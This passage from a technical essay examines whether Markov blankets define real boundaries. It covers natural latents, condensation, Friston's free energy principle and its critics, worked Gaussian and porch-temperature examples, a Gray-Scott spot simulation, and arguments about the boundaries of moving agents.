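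The size of C determines whether the theorem is useful in practice. For the two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a latent that never changes has an error of only 3.9 bits. If C were 2, the bound would be informative, because 2 bits is less than the constant latent's error.

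A stronger conjecture would have required D to mediate at least as well as Λ while keeping its redundancy error within a fixed multiple of Λ's. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which uses a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. Λ reveals the original bit in 1% of cases and is blank otherwise. It mediates slightly better than a constant latent, and its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well as Λ has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits. Making Λ blank more often increases the ratio between these two errors without limit.

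### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people have many concepts, and most of them apply to only part of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation spreads the shared information over many latents, each linked to a particular subset of the variables. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk that keeps its answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both involve differential equations, so it helps to put the equations in a separate notebook with both tags.

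A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the amount of text equals the joint entropy of the answers. Harwood (2026) notes in *Condensation* that this entropy is a lower bound on the average length of any encoding from which someone can recover the answers. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables approximately correspond. Each notebook, together with the more general notebooks above it, approximately determines its counterpart in the other condensation. A natural latent is the simple case where one notebook has every tag and each question also has its own notebook.

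Condensation offers a way to divide shared information into separate concepts, which the telephone theorem doesn't provide. But some systems, such as the two coins and Z, have no perfect or even approximate condensation. Each variable has one bit of entropy, any two have two bits, and all three together still have two. To match these totals, the desk would need a one-bit notebook for each pair of questions and another notebook, shared by all three, containing minus one bit, which is impossible.

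Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for weaker conditions that still make the latents approximately unique. In one example, there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. With enough observations of each die, different condensations should agree on the biases as latents. He wants less artificial examples, and some he considers have no clear gap between large and small scales. If two people divide a random walk into intervals at different points, a few of one person's latents approximately determine each of the other's. This agreement is looser than having the same concept, because the latents don't match one to one.

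### What is left of the blanket

The later definitions don't require choosing a sequence of blankets, but they still require choosing the parts of the system. The objection that the results depend on the choice of variables therefore applies to these definitions too.

A natural latent still screens off one part of a system from another, so it is a Markov blanket in the wider sense that doesn't require a graph. But it doesn't have to be a particular part of the system. The temperature of a gas and the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, for example, aren't nodes that a cut could pick out.

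Even so, the theorem about mediators connects natural latents to Wentworth's cuts. If a cut separates two parts of a causal graph, the values on the crossing arrows are a mediator between those parts, so they must determine every natural latent over them, at least approximately. For any boundary between two chunks of gas, the values that cross it contain enough information to work out the temperature.

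## What a Markov blanket is in active inference

In a gas, the choice of boundary between two chunks is arbitrary, but a cell's membrane seems to mark where the cell ends and its surroundings begin. Researchers in Friston's programme use Markov blankets to describe such boundaries, and then argue that one can describe whatever is inside as inferring what is outside.

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) took the term "Markov blanket", which Pearl had defined for Bayesian networks, and applied it to physical systems that change over time. He reasoned that if the parts of a system influence each other only over short distances, whatever lies between two distant parts must form a blanket. He then argued that any system with a blanket will appear to maintain its own structure, provided that the share of time it spends in each state stabilizes in the long run. If so, the kind of self-maintenance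 seen in living things is almost inevitable.

### The particular partition

Friston divided the states of such a system into four groups. He and his colleagues now call this a particular partition, because it picks out a "particle", their word for anything with a boundary. Their usual example is a single cell.

| Group | In a cell | Responds directly to |
|---|---|---|
| External | The surroundings | External, sensory and active states |
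| Sensory | The surface membrane | External, sensory and active states |
| Active | Actin filaments under the membrane | Sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal | The rest of the interior | Sensory, active and internal states |

The sensory and active states together make up the blanket. For example, when sugar reaches a cell, it binds to receptors in the membrane and so changes the chemistry inside. The interior then acts on the filaments, which push against the membrane and disturb the fluid outside. No group of states responds directly to both the internal and the external states. Random noise also affects each group, independently of the others.

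The blanket condition is the usual statement of conditional independence:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Someone who knows the state of the membrane and the filaments therefore learns nothing more about the interior by examining the surroundings.

This condition is about a single moment, whereas the table describes influences over time. Suppose a patch of membrane occasionally releases a burst of some chemical, both inwards and outwards, and then returns to normal. You can't tell from the membrane's present state whether there has been a burst. But finding the chemical outside makes it more likely that there is some inside, so the blanket condition fails even though the table allows every influence involved.

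Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different publications had used the two conditions as definitions of a Markov blanket, and proved that neither implies the other. One of their examples has a single variable of each kind and only the influences in the table, yet its internal and external states still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the blanket is known. In another example, the internal and external states influence each other directly, but these influences are so finely balanced that the blanket condition still holds.

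In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) agreed that the conditions are generally independent. They replied that the free energy principle applies only to systems that meet both, and acknowledged that early formulations hadn't made this explicit.

### From a blanket to a belief

With the partition in place, the standard argument has five steps:

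1. The system has a steady-state density, so the probability of finding it in any given state doesn't change with time.
2. The blanket condition holds for this density.
3. A smooth map links the expected internal state, given the blanket, to the expected external state, given the same blanket.
4. The expected internal state encodes a belief about the external states. A belief here is just a probability distribution.
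5. On average, the internal states move in a way that reduces free energy.

The first three steps are assumptions about the system. The fourth is a definition, and the fifth follows only if we also assume something about how the system moves.

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) start from a steady state because they define a thing by its conditional independences, which are properties of a probability distribution. If the distribution kept changing, the thing might exist only for an instant. They therefore consider distributions that stay fixed over the period of interest. This assumption is plausible for a cell over a few minutes, but not over its whole life, because cells grow, divide and die.

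The map in the third step doesn't always exist. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, worked out when it does for systems with a Gaussian steady-state density. Their simplest example has one external variable η, one blanket variable b and one internal variable μ, with a joint density proportional to

exp(−(η² + b² + μ² + ηb + bμ))

The exponent has no term that combines η with μ, so the blanket condition holds. Given b, the external and internal states each have a mean of −b/2 and a variance of 1/2. If b is 2, for example, both means are −1. The map is very simple here because the two expected states are always equal.

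In general, the map exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. Suppose a cell has separate receptors for sugar and acid, but its interior responds only to the total number of occupied receptors. Sugary and acidic surroundings could then lead to the same expected interior, so no map could recover the expected surroundings from it.

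Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) treats the map as guaranteed, because every blanket state has a unique pair of most likely internal and external states. With the two receptors, each blanket state has a unique pair, but the same internal state appears in two different pairs, so uniqueness isn't enough to guarantee the map. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) lists the map as one of the principle's assumptions, which seems right.

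The assumption is often easy to satisfy in theory. Da Costa and colleagues show that if there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, and the couplings between them take random values, the map exists with probability 1. But they point out that the pathways from the eye compress its signals, so many patterns of light on the retina produce the same activity in the visual cortex. The map then exists only if the lost differences don't affect which scene to expect.

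For the fourth step, Friston and colleagues write that one can "stipulatively define" the encoded belief q as the correct distribution over external states given the blanket. In the Gaussian example, an expected internal state of −1 encodes a belief with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1/2.

The definition makes the gap between q and the correct distribution zero, so free energy equals the surprise of the blanket and internal states, −ln p(blanket, internal). The fifth step therefore only requires showing that the internal states tend to become less surprising.

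At a steady state, the system's average motion has two parts. One pushes it towards more probable states, which offsets the spreading effect of noise, and the other circulates between equally probable states. This version also assumes that the circulating part doesn't couple the internal and active states to the sensory and external ones. So its claim that internal states reduce free energy means little more than that they tend to return to the conditions in which the system is usually found.

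Friston and colleagues describe the free energy principle as almost tautological. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. In their view, the principle can't turn out to be false because it is a piece of mathematics, although a model of a particular organism can. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) is also careful, writing that systems that maintain themselves can, "under suitable assumptions", be described as if they minimise free energy.

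### The counterexample to the original lemma

Friston made a stronger claim in 2013. In his version, the belief depended on the actual internal state instead of the expected one. He stated in his free energy lemma that the motion of the internal and active states always reduces a free energy built from such a belief. He also argued that the belief must then equal the correct distribution over external states.

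Biehl and colleagues disproved both claims. They constructed systems that satisfy both blanket conditions but in which no belief that depends only on the internal state gives the right motion. In other systems such a belief exists, but it can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. Friston's argument that the gap between the two distributions must be zero fails because it infers from the gap's zero slope that the gap is at its minimum. A slope that is zero everywhere means only that the gap stays constant as the internal and active states vary, and that constant can be any size.

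In their reply, Friston and colleagues dismissed the counterexamples for not using expected internal states, but admitted that the 2013 paper had failed to specify these. They found it unremarkable that the gap between free energy and surprise could be large, noting that approximate inference in statistics only needs free energy to be an upper bound on surprise. That is true, but statisticians choose q to make the gap small. If nothing limits the gap, the encoded belief could be badly wrong, and there would be little reason to call the process inference.

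Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to the version with expected internal states, but regard it as a different theory. The expected internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it isn't clear that the interior, rather than the blanket, encodes the belief. By the data processing inequality, the actual internal state can't contain more information about the outside than the blanket does, and it may contain much less. In the Gaussian example above, the blanket state and the expected internal state each contain about 0.29 bits of information about the external state, while the actual internal state contains only about 0.08 bits.

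This difference shrinks if the internal state stays close to its expected value, which may happen in large systems because their random fluctuations tend to average out. But in a small system, an observer would have to average the internal state over many occasions with the same blanket state to recover the belief.

### Paths instead of states

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) does not assume a steady state. It replaces the state of each group at one moment with the group's path, meaning its whole trajectory over some period. The blanket condition becomes that the internal path is independent of the external path, given the blanket path. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* derives the same result when the starting states are also given.

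This condition follows from the influences in the table. In the chemical burst example, the burst can be inferred from the membrane's history but not from its present state. Wentworth's closed box works the same way, since its blanket includes the state of the walls for the whole time the box is shut. The condition also requires that no group responds to both sides, because a membrane state that did would be a collider, and knowing its history would make the interior and the surroundings statistically dependent.

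The path version therefore doesn't need the first assumption and can derive the second, but it still needs a map. Each blanket path has a most likely internal path, the one the interior would follow without noise. Friston and colleagues require different blanket paths to have different most likely internal paths. An interior unaffected by even one detail of the membrane's history would violate this, although a weaker condition like the one in the Gaussian case might still hold. For nonlinear systems, they argue that many maps between spaces of paths have the required property. This makes it reasonable to look for such maps but doesn't show that any particular cell has one.

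The encoded belief is again correct by definition, so the most likely internal path minimises free energy. Friston and colleagues ask whether this explains the internal dynamics or only describes them. They answer that outsiders can observe only the blanket, and so can say only that the interior looks as if it is inferring external paths. Biologists do measure the insides of cells, but a probe that reached the interior would add an influence that the partition rules out.

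Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, consider the path version the most general, but note that it does not specify how the internal states move. They draw more detailed conclusions for systems with a steady state. If the most likely external state changes over time, the most likely internal state tracks it. If the most likely external state does not change, the most likely internal state merely matches it, and they consider the principle uninformative about such systems.

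### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues focus less on these proofs than on what can be concluded from them about real cells and minds. They link Pearl blankets to "inference with a model", in which scientists use a statistical model to study a system, or try to work out what model an animal uses to interpret its surroundings. They link Friston blankets, the supposedly real boundaries, to "inference within a model", in which the system itself is the model.

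Other researchers have used Friston blankets to argue about where minds and living things end, and even to support the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating system. Bruineberg and colleagues think the mathematics alone doesn't settle such questions. In their view, adding premises about which boundaries are real might settle them, but the answers would then depend mostly on those premises.

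Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replied that both kinds are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings. Pearl blankets arise in static statistical problems, and Friston blankets in systems that change over time. He compares this to the number 1, which is the same number among the whole numbers and the real numbers, even though only the real numbers include values between 1 and 2. Ramstead also takes an instrumentalist view of the free energy principle, treating scientific models as useful fictions. On this view, scientists can use blankets to model the boundaries of organisms without claiming to have discovered the blankets in nature.

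Ramstead is right that both uses rely on the same kind of conditional independence. But active inference adds the split into sensory and active states to the definition, and the pattern of influences in the table isn't equivalent to the blanket condition at a single moment. Ramstead also concedes much of the philosophical criticism by taking an instrumentalist view, because a useful fiction can't determine where a mind really ends.

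Published descriptions of the principle differ on this point. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, an earlier paper by Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, describes a blanket as something that "we use to stipulatively individuate a system", which fits Ramstead's reply. Friston and colleagues, however, treat the independence of internal and external paths as "a necessary and sufficient condition for something to exist", in the sense that one can distinguish it from everything else. Readers understandably take this as a claim about the world.

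In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that confusing the two readings is dangerous, but they see a continuum between them. A researcher might start with a blanket as a convenient tool, then add details such as how a cell produces its own membrane. As the model becomes more specific about mechanisms, it becomes more reasonable to treat its boundary as an approximation to a real one. They think the blanket is still useful because it specifies the part of the model that deals with boundaries.

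They draw a similar distinction between being a model and having one. A Watt governor uses spinning weights to control the speed of a steam engine. An outside observer can describe it as a model of its environment, but it doesn't contain a model that it uses to make inferences. A brain may well contain one. Seth and colleagues suggest that scientists can justify saying a system has a model if doing so leads to testable predictions they wouldn't otherwise have made. Finding a Markov blanket isn't enough to justify the claim, because a governor could have one too.

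## Whether local interaction guarantees a Markov blanket

Wentworth and Friston both reason that because things directly affect only their neighbours, whatever lies between two distant things should screen them off from each other. This is broadly true conditional on the whole history of what lies between, but generally false conditional on only its present state. Wentworth's cuts include that history, whereas the steady-state version of the free energy principle requires a blanket at a single moment.

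### A porch between the outdoors and a hall

Suppose the outdoor air affects the temperature of a porch, and the porch affects the temperature of a hall, with no influence in the other direction. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the three temperatures, measured from their averages. Each decays towards its average at rate 1, while independent noise with a variance of 2 per unit of time keeps disturbing it:

dX₁/dt = −X₁ + noise

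dX₂/dt = X₁ − X₂ + noise

dX₃/dt = X₂ − X₃ + noise

At steady state, noise and the influences between variables add to each variance and covariance as fast as decay reduces it. Decay reduces each one at a rate of twice its current value. Noise adds to the outdoor variance at a rate of 2, so that variance settles at 1. The outdoors' influence on the porch adds to their covariance at a rate equal to the outdoor variance, so the covariance settles at 1/2. The same method gives a porch variance of 3/2 and covariances of 1/4 between the outdoors and the hall and 7/8 between the porch and the hall.

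These variables have a joint Gaussian distribution. Once we know the porch's present temperature, the covariance that remains between the outdoors and the hall is therefore

1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8) / (3/2) = −1/24

This isn't zero, so someone who has read the porch thermometer can still improve their guess about the hall's temperature by reading the one outside. To see why the sign is negative, suppose the porch is at its average temperature on an unusually warm day. The warm air has probably been heating the porch, so the porch was probably cooler a short while ago. The hall lags behind the porch, so it is probably still a little cool.

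We can also calculate the number from the porch's past temperatures. The hall's temperature is a weighted sum of them plus noise, with a weight of e⁻ˢ on the temperature s units of time ago. Given the porch's present temperature, the covariance between the outdoor temperature and that past porch temperature is −se⁻ˢ/6. Multiplying this covariance by the weight and integrating over s gives −1/24 again.

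The dependence disappears given the porch's whole history. In the graph unrolled in time, a cut that separates the outdoor and porch nodes from the hall nodes crosses only the arrows from the porch to the hall. The blanket is the porch's temperature at every moment, and by the earlier proof about cuts it screens off the outdoors from the hall exactly. A fairly short history is nearly as good. Knowing the porch's temperature over the last unit of time shrinks the covariance from about −0.042 to −0.004, and knowing it over the last two units shrinks it to −0.0003.

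Knowing just the porch's present temperature reduces the information shared by the outdoor and hall temperatures from about 0.024 bits to 0.001 bits. Weaker influences also make the failure much smaller. Halving the strength of both arrows divides the remaining covariance by 12. But other arrangements of the same three variables behave differently, as their correlations show.

| Arrangement | Correlation of the outer two | Given the middle one now | Given its history up to now |
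|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain, strength 1 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Middle drives both others, strength 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Neighbours affect each other equally, strength 1/2 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.05 |

A middle variable that drives the other two is like a heater with fluctuating output between two rooms. In a graph without time, a common cause screens off its effects from each other. But here both rooms retain heat from a few minutes ago, which can't be inferred from the heater's present output, so much of the correlation between their temperatures remains even when that output is known.

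With symmetric coupling, the middle variable's present state is an exact blanket, but its history isn't, because the middle variable responds to both neighbours and is therefore a collider. For example, if the porch has been warming faster than the weather can explain, the hall is probably warm. A cut between the porch and the hall would have arrows crossing it in both directions, so its blanket would include the hall's own history and leave nothing of the hall to screen off. In a row of four rooms, the histories of the middle two do screen off the outer two from each other. So a blanket at one moment doesn't guarantee a blanket over a history, or the reverse.

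Wentworth's closed box is unaffected, because its blanket is already a history. His layers of air around a toaster form a Markov chain if each blanket includes everything that crossed its surface over time, but successive snapshots of the layers may not form one.

### What a pattern of influences can guarantee

The porch isn't an unlucky case. In *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions*, Boege, Drton and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly which independences at steady state follow from the pattern of direct influences alone. They studied continuous systems in which independent noise disturbs every variable, including systems with loops and nonlinear influences. They call one variable an ancestor of another if arrows lead from the first to the second, possibly through other variables, and count each variable as its own ancestor.

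Boege and colleagues proved that two sets of variables with no common ancestor are independent, and that all other guaranteed independences, including the conditional ones, follow from these. For any independence that doesn't follow from them, some system with the same pattern of influences violates it, and the counterexample can be a linear system with equal noise in every variable. They point out that this differs radically from d-separation, where knowing the middle of a chain blocks the dependence between its ends.

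In the porch example, the outdoor temperature is an ancestor of all three variables, so the pattern of influence doesn't guarantee any independence. The same is true of a particular partition, where influence can run from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external ones, making every state an ancestor of every other. Friston's restrictions on which groups can affect which therefore never guarantee a blanket at a single moment. A system can still have one if its influences have suitable strengths, as in the symmetric rooms.

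Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, their commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper. They argue that we rarely have reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given the present sensory and active states, and often have reason to expect the opposite. Under mild assumptions, however, internal and external states are independent given the history of the sensory and active states.

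### Blankets away from equilibrium

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* examines how often the strengths of the influences produce a blanket when their pattern alone doesn't guarantee one, in linear systems with weak coupling. To a first approximation, the permitted influences do produce a blanket, but at the next level of accuracy a direct statistical link appears between internal and external states. The size of this link depends on a sum, over the blanket variables, of each variable's influence on the external state multiplied by its influence on the internal state.

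The heater in the table is the simplest example, with one blanket variable driving both sides. Friston's partition lets sensory and active states influence both sides too, so a blanket exists only if these contributions cancel or are absent. They are absent if influence runs around the loop in only one direction, because each blanket variable then drives just one side. The porch has the same structure, which is why its failure is so small. With stronger coupling, even these arrangements generally lack a blanket unless the influences are symmetric.

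*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* also examines a strict form of the standard argument, in which the circulating part of the system's motion must not couple any of the four groups to another. In the weakly coupled systems, this forces the groups into a row, external–sensory–active–internal, in which neighbouring groups affect each other equally. The weaker requirement described earlier, which separates only the internal and active states from the external and sensory ones, still produces the row to a first approximation, but only the sensory and active states must affect each other equally. Neither arrangement describes an organism well. A bacterium's swimming changes which chemicals reach it, but there is no reason for this effect to equal the effect of those chemicals on its swimming.

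Symmetry helps because it puts a system at thermodynamic equilibrium, where a film of it would look statistically the same run forwards or backwards. At equilibrium, a state's probability depends on its energy. If the internal and external states interact only through the blanket, the energy is the sum of one part that depends on the internal and blanket states and another that depends on the external and blanket states. Given the blanket states, the probability then splits into a factor for the internal states and a factor for the external states, which is the blanket condition. But living things stay alive by taking in energy and giving off heat, which keeps them away from equilibrium, so this argument does not cover them.

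Friston objected that linear systems describe living things badly. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested two nonlinear systems. One was a pair of Lorenz systems, simple sets of equations known for chaotic behaviour, coupled through one variable in each. An earlier paper by Friston and others had found a blanket between them after approximating their joint distribution with a Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues estimated the dependence without that approximation, using ten million simulated trajectories, and found no blanket. They note that the earlier paper had claimed a blanket only for the approximation.

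Their other test used a network of six two-state units, small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They generated 10,000 sets of random connection strengths for each setting. With symmetric connections, the internal and external units were exactly independent given the blanket. Asymmetric connections made them dependent, and the dependence tended to be larger in networks further from equilibrium. They measured distance from equilibrium by entropy production, which indicates how easily someone could tell a film of the network played forward from one played in reverse.

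This is good evidence that nonlinearity doesn't automatically make the blanket condition hold. But both systems had only six variables, and Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that much larger systems might behave differently.

### The case for blankets in large systems

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that a lack of direct influence doesn't guarantee a blanket. They derive the extra condition for systems with a Gaussian steady state. If the circulating motion doesn't couple the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones, the condition applies to each pair of one external and one internal state. For each sensory state, the strength of its coupling to the external state through the circulating motion is multiplied by its statistical link with the internal state. A blanket exists exactly when, for every pair, these products add up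 to zero across the sensory states.

Heins and Da Costa then argue that this condition may be common in large systems. If all these links are local, each list consists mostly of zeros. Two long lists with only a few nonzero entries, placed at random, are unlikely to have nonzero entries in the same place, so their product is probably zero. Heins and Da Costa say this depends on assumptions about real systems, and they leave open whether realistic models satisfy the condition. Friston and colleagues had similarly suggested that suitable flows may be ubiquitous in systems with short-range coupling.

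But in a local system, the nonzero entries are concentrated among near neighbours rather than placed at random. An external and an internal state that face each other across a thin membrane may both be linked to the patch of membrane between them, so their lists overlap there. The argument works much better for states far from the boundary, which have no neighbours in common. The premise that statistical links are local also assumes much of what the argument is meant to show, because it means that most pairs of variables are independent given the rest.

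*Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) offers a proof for a weaker kind of blanket. No living system is completely sealed, so a weak blanket only has to screen off the variables that matter for identifying the system, over a suitable timescale. Its quality depends on a "blanket index" built from the same sums of products, with zero meaning an exact blanket.

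The theorem treats the terms in each sum as random. They have to average zero, be independent of one another and stay below some maximum size h. Sakthivadivel also assumes that the system has separate fast and slow timescales, so that brief exchanges with the surroundings average out. If the system has n variables and each sum is divided by its largest possible value, h(n − 1), the chance that the result exceeds a small number ε is less than

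2 exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For 10,001 variables and an ε of 0.05, that is less than one in 100,000 for any given pair of one internal and one external variable. One extension allows some dependence among the terms, and another covers certain nonlinear systems. Sakthivadivel describes the systems that meet these assumptions as "a more particular class of complex systems" than physical systems in general.

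The theorem relies on the tendency of random positive and negative numbers to cancel when averaged. It supports less about blankets than it seems to, because it limits the sum only as a share of its maximum, while the remaining dependence between two variables is determined by the sum itself. If 10,000 terms are each +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically around 100, which is only 1% of the maximum but 100 times the size of a single term. This typical total grows as the system gets larger. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the result concerns relative "blanketedness".

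Small dependences between individual pairs can also add up. Suppose there are 1,000 internal and 1,000 external variables, with no correlations within either group. If every internal variable still has a correlation of 0.01 or −0.01, chosen at random, with each external variable once the blanket is known, then each pair shares almost no information, but the two groups together share about 80 bits.

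The assumption that the terms average zero is also doubtful. The patches of membrane that release bursts of a chemical both inwards and outwards each push the inside and the outside in the same direction, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling. Sakthivadivel notes that weak blankets would still be common if the average were small but nonzero, but the conclusion that they become exact in the limit would no longer follow.

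In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Ramstead describes the conjecture that large systems have blankets as mathematically proven, and writes that essentially all systems have them in the limit "in the appropriate sense". This summary is too strong, even though he explains that the proof concerns softened blankets. The theorem makes weak blankets plausible in large systems whose cross-boundary links are random and unbiased, and someone has to check whether a given cell or brain meets that condition.

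### Self-replicating chemical spots

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the blanket condition in the Gray–Scott model, a much larger simulated system with purely local chemistry. In the model, two chemicals react and diffuse across a surface. One is a steadily supplied food, and the other, the activator, turns the food into more of itself and gradually decays. Under suitable conditions, the activator forms spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die, a self-replication Pearson had described in 1993. The spots last, exchange material with their surroundings and have fairly clear edges, so they seem good candidates for Markov blankets.

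The simulation used a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a typical spot had a radius of about 21 pixels. Pearson summarised each spot's interior by the average activator concentration in its core, and its exterior by the average in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside its edge. The proposed blanket was the net flow of each chemical across the edge.

The main analysis used 500 snapshots from one long run, which gave 96,315 observations, each of one spot at one moment. Another 2,500 runs, in three sets, gave about 1.4 million more. Interior and exterior concentrations had a correlation of about −0.24, which weakened only to about −0.19 after accounting for the flow. Pearson measured mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), averaging over 20 samples of 8,000 observations.

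| What is known about the boundary | Dependence between interior and exterior (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Net flows across it | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at it | 0.061 |

Knowing the flows increased the dependence by 73% and increased it in all 20 samples. This is probably because flow is a collider, meaning that both sides affect it. Chemicals diffuse from higher to lower concentrations, so the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If we know the flow, a higher concentration on one side suggests a higher concentration on the other. The concentration at the edge is a better candidate for a blanket, because each side can affect the other through it. Knowing it reduced the dependence, but only by 19%.

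Pearson found that neither crowding, the spots' ages or sizes, nor changes affecting the whole surface at once explained the dependence. Identifying the spots by a different method gave a similar result, and conditioning on the flows raised the dependence from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. But in a group of touching spots that this method had to separate, conditioning on the flows reduced a small dependence by more than half.

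The flows would still fail as a blanket if the interior and exterior were described in full instead of by averages. By the data processing inequality, the full descriptions must share at least as much information, given the same flows, as the averages do. This assumes that the outlines used to define the two sides don't depend on the concentrations being compared, which Pearson considers reasonable but unverified. The inequality doesn't apply to the choice of blanket, however. Two net flows are a very crude description of a spot's whole edge, and a fuller one might screen off much more.

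### How thick does the blanket have to be?

The next test used a band of the surrounding surface as the blanket. Pearson summarised the band by three averages of each chemical, kept the flows, and measured the dependence between the spot's core and a 24-pixel ring beyond the band, so the blanket contained none of the exterior being tested. The same test on disks placed between the spots served as a control.

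| Dependence in nats, by width of band | No band | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The slightly negative values are errors in the estimates. A band about as thick as the spot's radius removes essentially all the measured dependence, and thicker bands remove no more. This fits both Friston's argument from short-range influences and the reply that local systems should have blankets of some thickness. But the empty disks need a band of only 16 pixels, so screening off is a property of the chemical field, and finding it around a spot doesn't distinguish the spot from any other patch of the surface. Only the extra 8 pixels that spots need are specific to them, and the figures for the disks come from a single sample.

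A thick band probably helps because it contains traces of the edge's recent past, since food and activator that recently crossed the edge are now further out. The rooms show the same effect. With two rooms between the outdoors and the hall instead of one, the dependence that remains given those rooms' present temperatures falls from about 0.001 bits to 0.0001. Part of that fall is due to the greater distance, but the share of the original dependence that remains also drops, from 4.5% to 2.4%.

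Distance complicates the band test too. As the band gets thicker, the exterior ring moves further from the spot, and the linear dependence is already concentrated within about one radius of the edge. Some of the fall in dependence might therefore have happened even without conditioning on the band. This result is also less secure than the failure of the thin boundary. By the data processing inequality, a positive dependence between two averages proves that the full descriptions are dependent, but when the value is near zero, finer details of the interior and exterior could still share information.

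Pearson also lists several limits on the experiment as a test of the free energy principle. It covers one set of chemical conditions, and the simulated chemistry is deterministic, whereas Friston's argument assumes random noise. Most importantly, every blanket in the experiment describes a single instant, so the results don't count against the version of the principle that uses paths. Testing that version would require recording what happens at each spot's edge over time, while the edge moves, stretches and eventually divides.

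## Blankets around things that move

A flame travelling down a fuse burns different fuel at every moment, and an animal crossing a field passes through one patch of space after another. Sam Eisenstat, who developed condensation, argued that if the nodes of a causal graph are patches of space, no fixed set of nodes can be the animal. Abram Demski published the argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) and concluded that attempts to mark off agents with Markov blankets were doomed.

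One can draw a Markov blanket around something that moves if it always takes the same path, because it then always occupies the same nodes in a graph unrolled in time. This doesn't work if its direction or speed depends on what it meets on the way, as is true of almost anything we would call an agent. The model's graph determines which nodes form a blanket, whatever values the variables take, so the blanket can't change according to which way the agent goes.

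*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary of his position in the form of a conversation, gives the example of a grasshopper that might hop in either of two directions. Suppose each hop takes it one row forward on a grid and one column to the left or right. Over ten hops, there are 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 combinations of cell and moment where it might be, and it occupies 11 of them. A region that covers every possible path is five-sixths empty on every crossing. A region limited to the combinations certain to hold the grasshopper contains only its starting position. Both regions have Markov blankets, but neither matches the grasshopper.

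Martin Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), had already made much the same argument about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. A glider may travel in different directions in different runs, or never appear, but a set of variables is the same in every run. Biehl therefore concluded that an entity has to be a pattern of values rather than a set of variables.

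Biehl and Polani's *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) uses such patterns to define actions. It compares two entities that occupy the same cells in identical surroundings but differ a moment later. They have performed value actions if they still occupy the same cells but with different values, and extent actions if they now occupy different cells, as when two grasshoppers hop in different directions from the same spot. The usual models of an agent exchanging signals with its environment allow only value actions, and Biehl and Polani note that nobody had yet worked out information measures for extent actions.

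### A blanket that follows the grasshopper

Wentworth replied that Demski's argument applies only to blankets read off a graph. In the wider sense, a blanket can include the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, even though the skin moves from patch to patch. Demski marked his post "no longer endorsed" and later explained that the argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

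Wentworth had expected more objections, so he raised one himself. If we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which variables, or which functions of variables, form its blanket. If we do know which ones form it, we have presumably already conditioned on the agent's location. He thought this argument was basically correct, though he still believed that agents' boundaries were Markov blankets. Demski, now defending blankets, replied that someone can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

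The grid shows that Demski was right about this. Suppose each cell is sunny or shady at random, with the light redrawn at every moment. The grasshopper is either hot or cold, with equal probability, and stays that way. A hot one tends to hop right from sun and left from shade, and a cold one tends to do the opposite. Both follow their rule on 90% of hops. Let the blanket be a record of the light the grasshopper felt and the hops it made. For any particular record,

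P(record | inside, outside) = g(inside) × h(outside)

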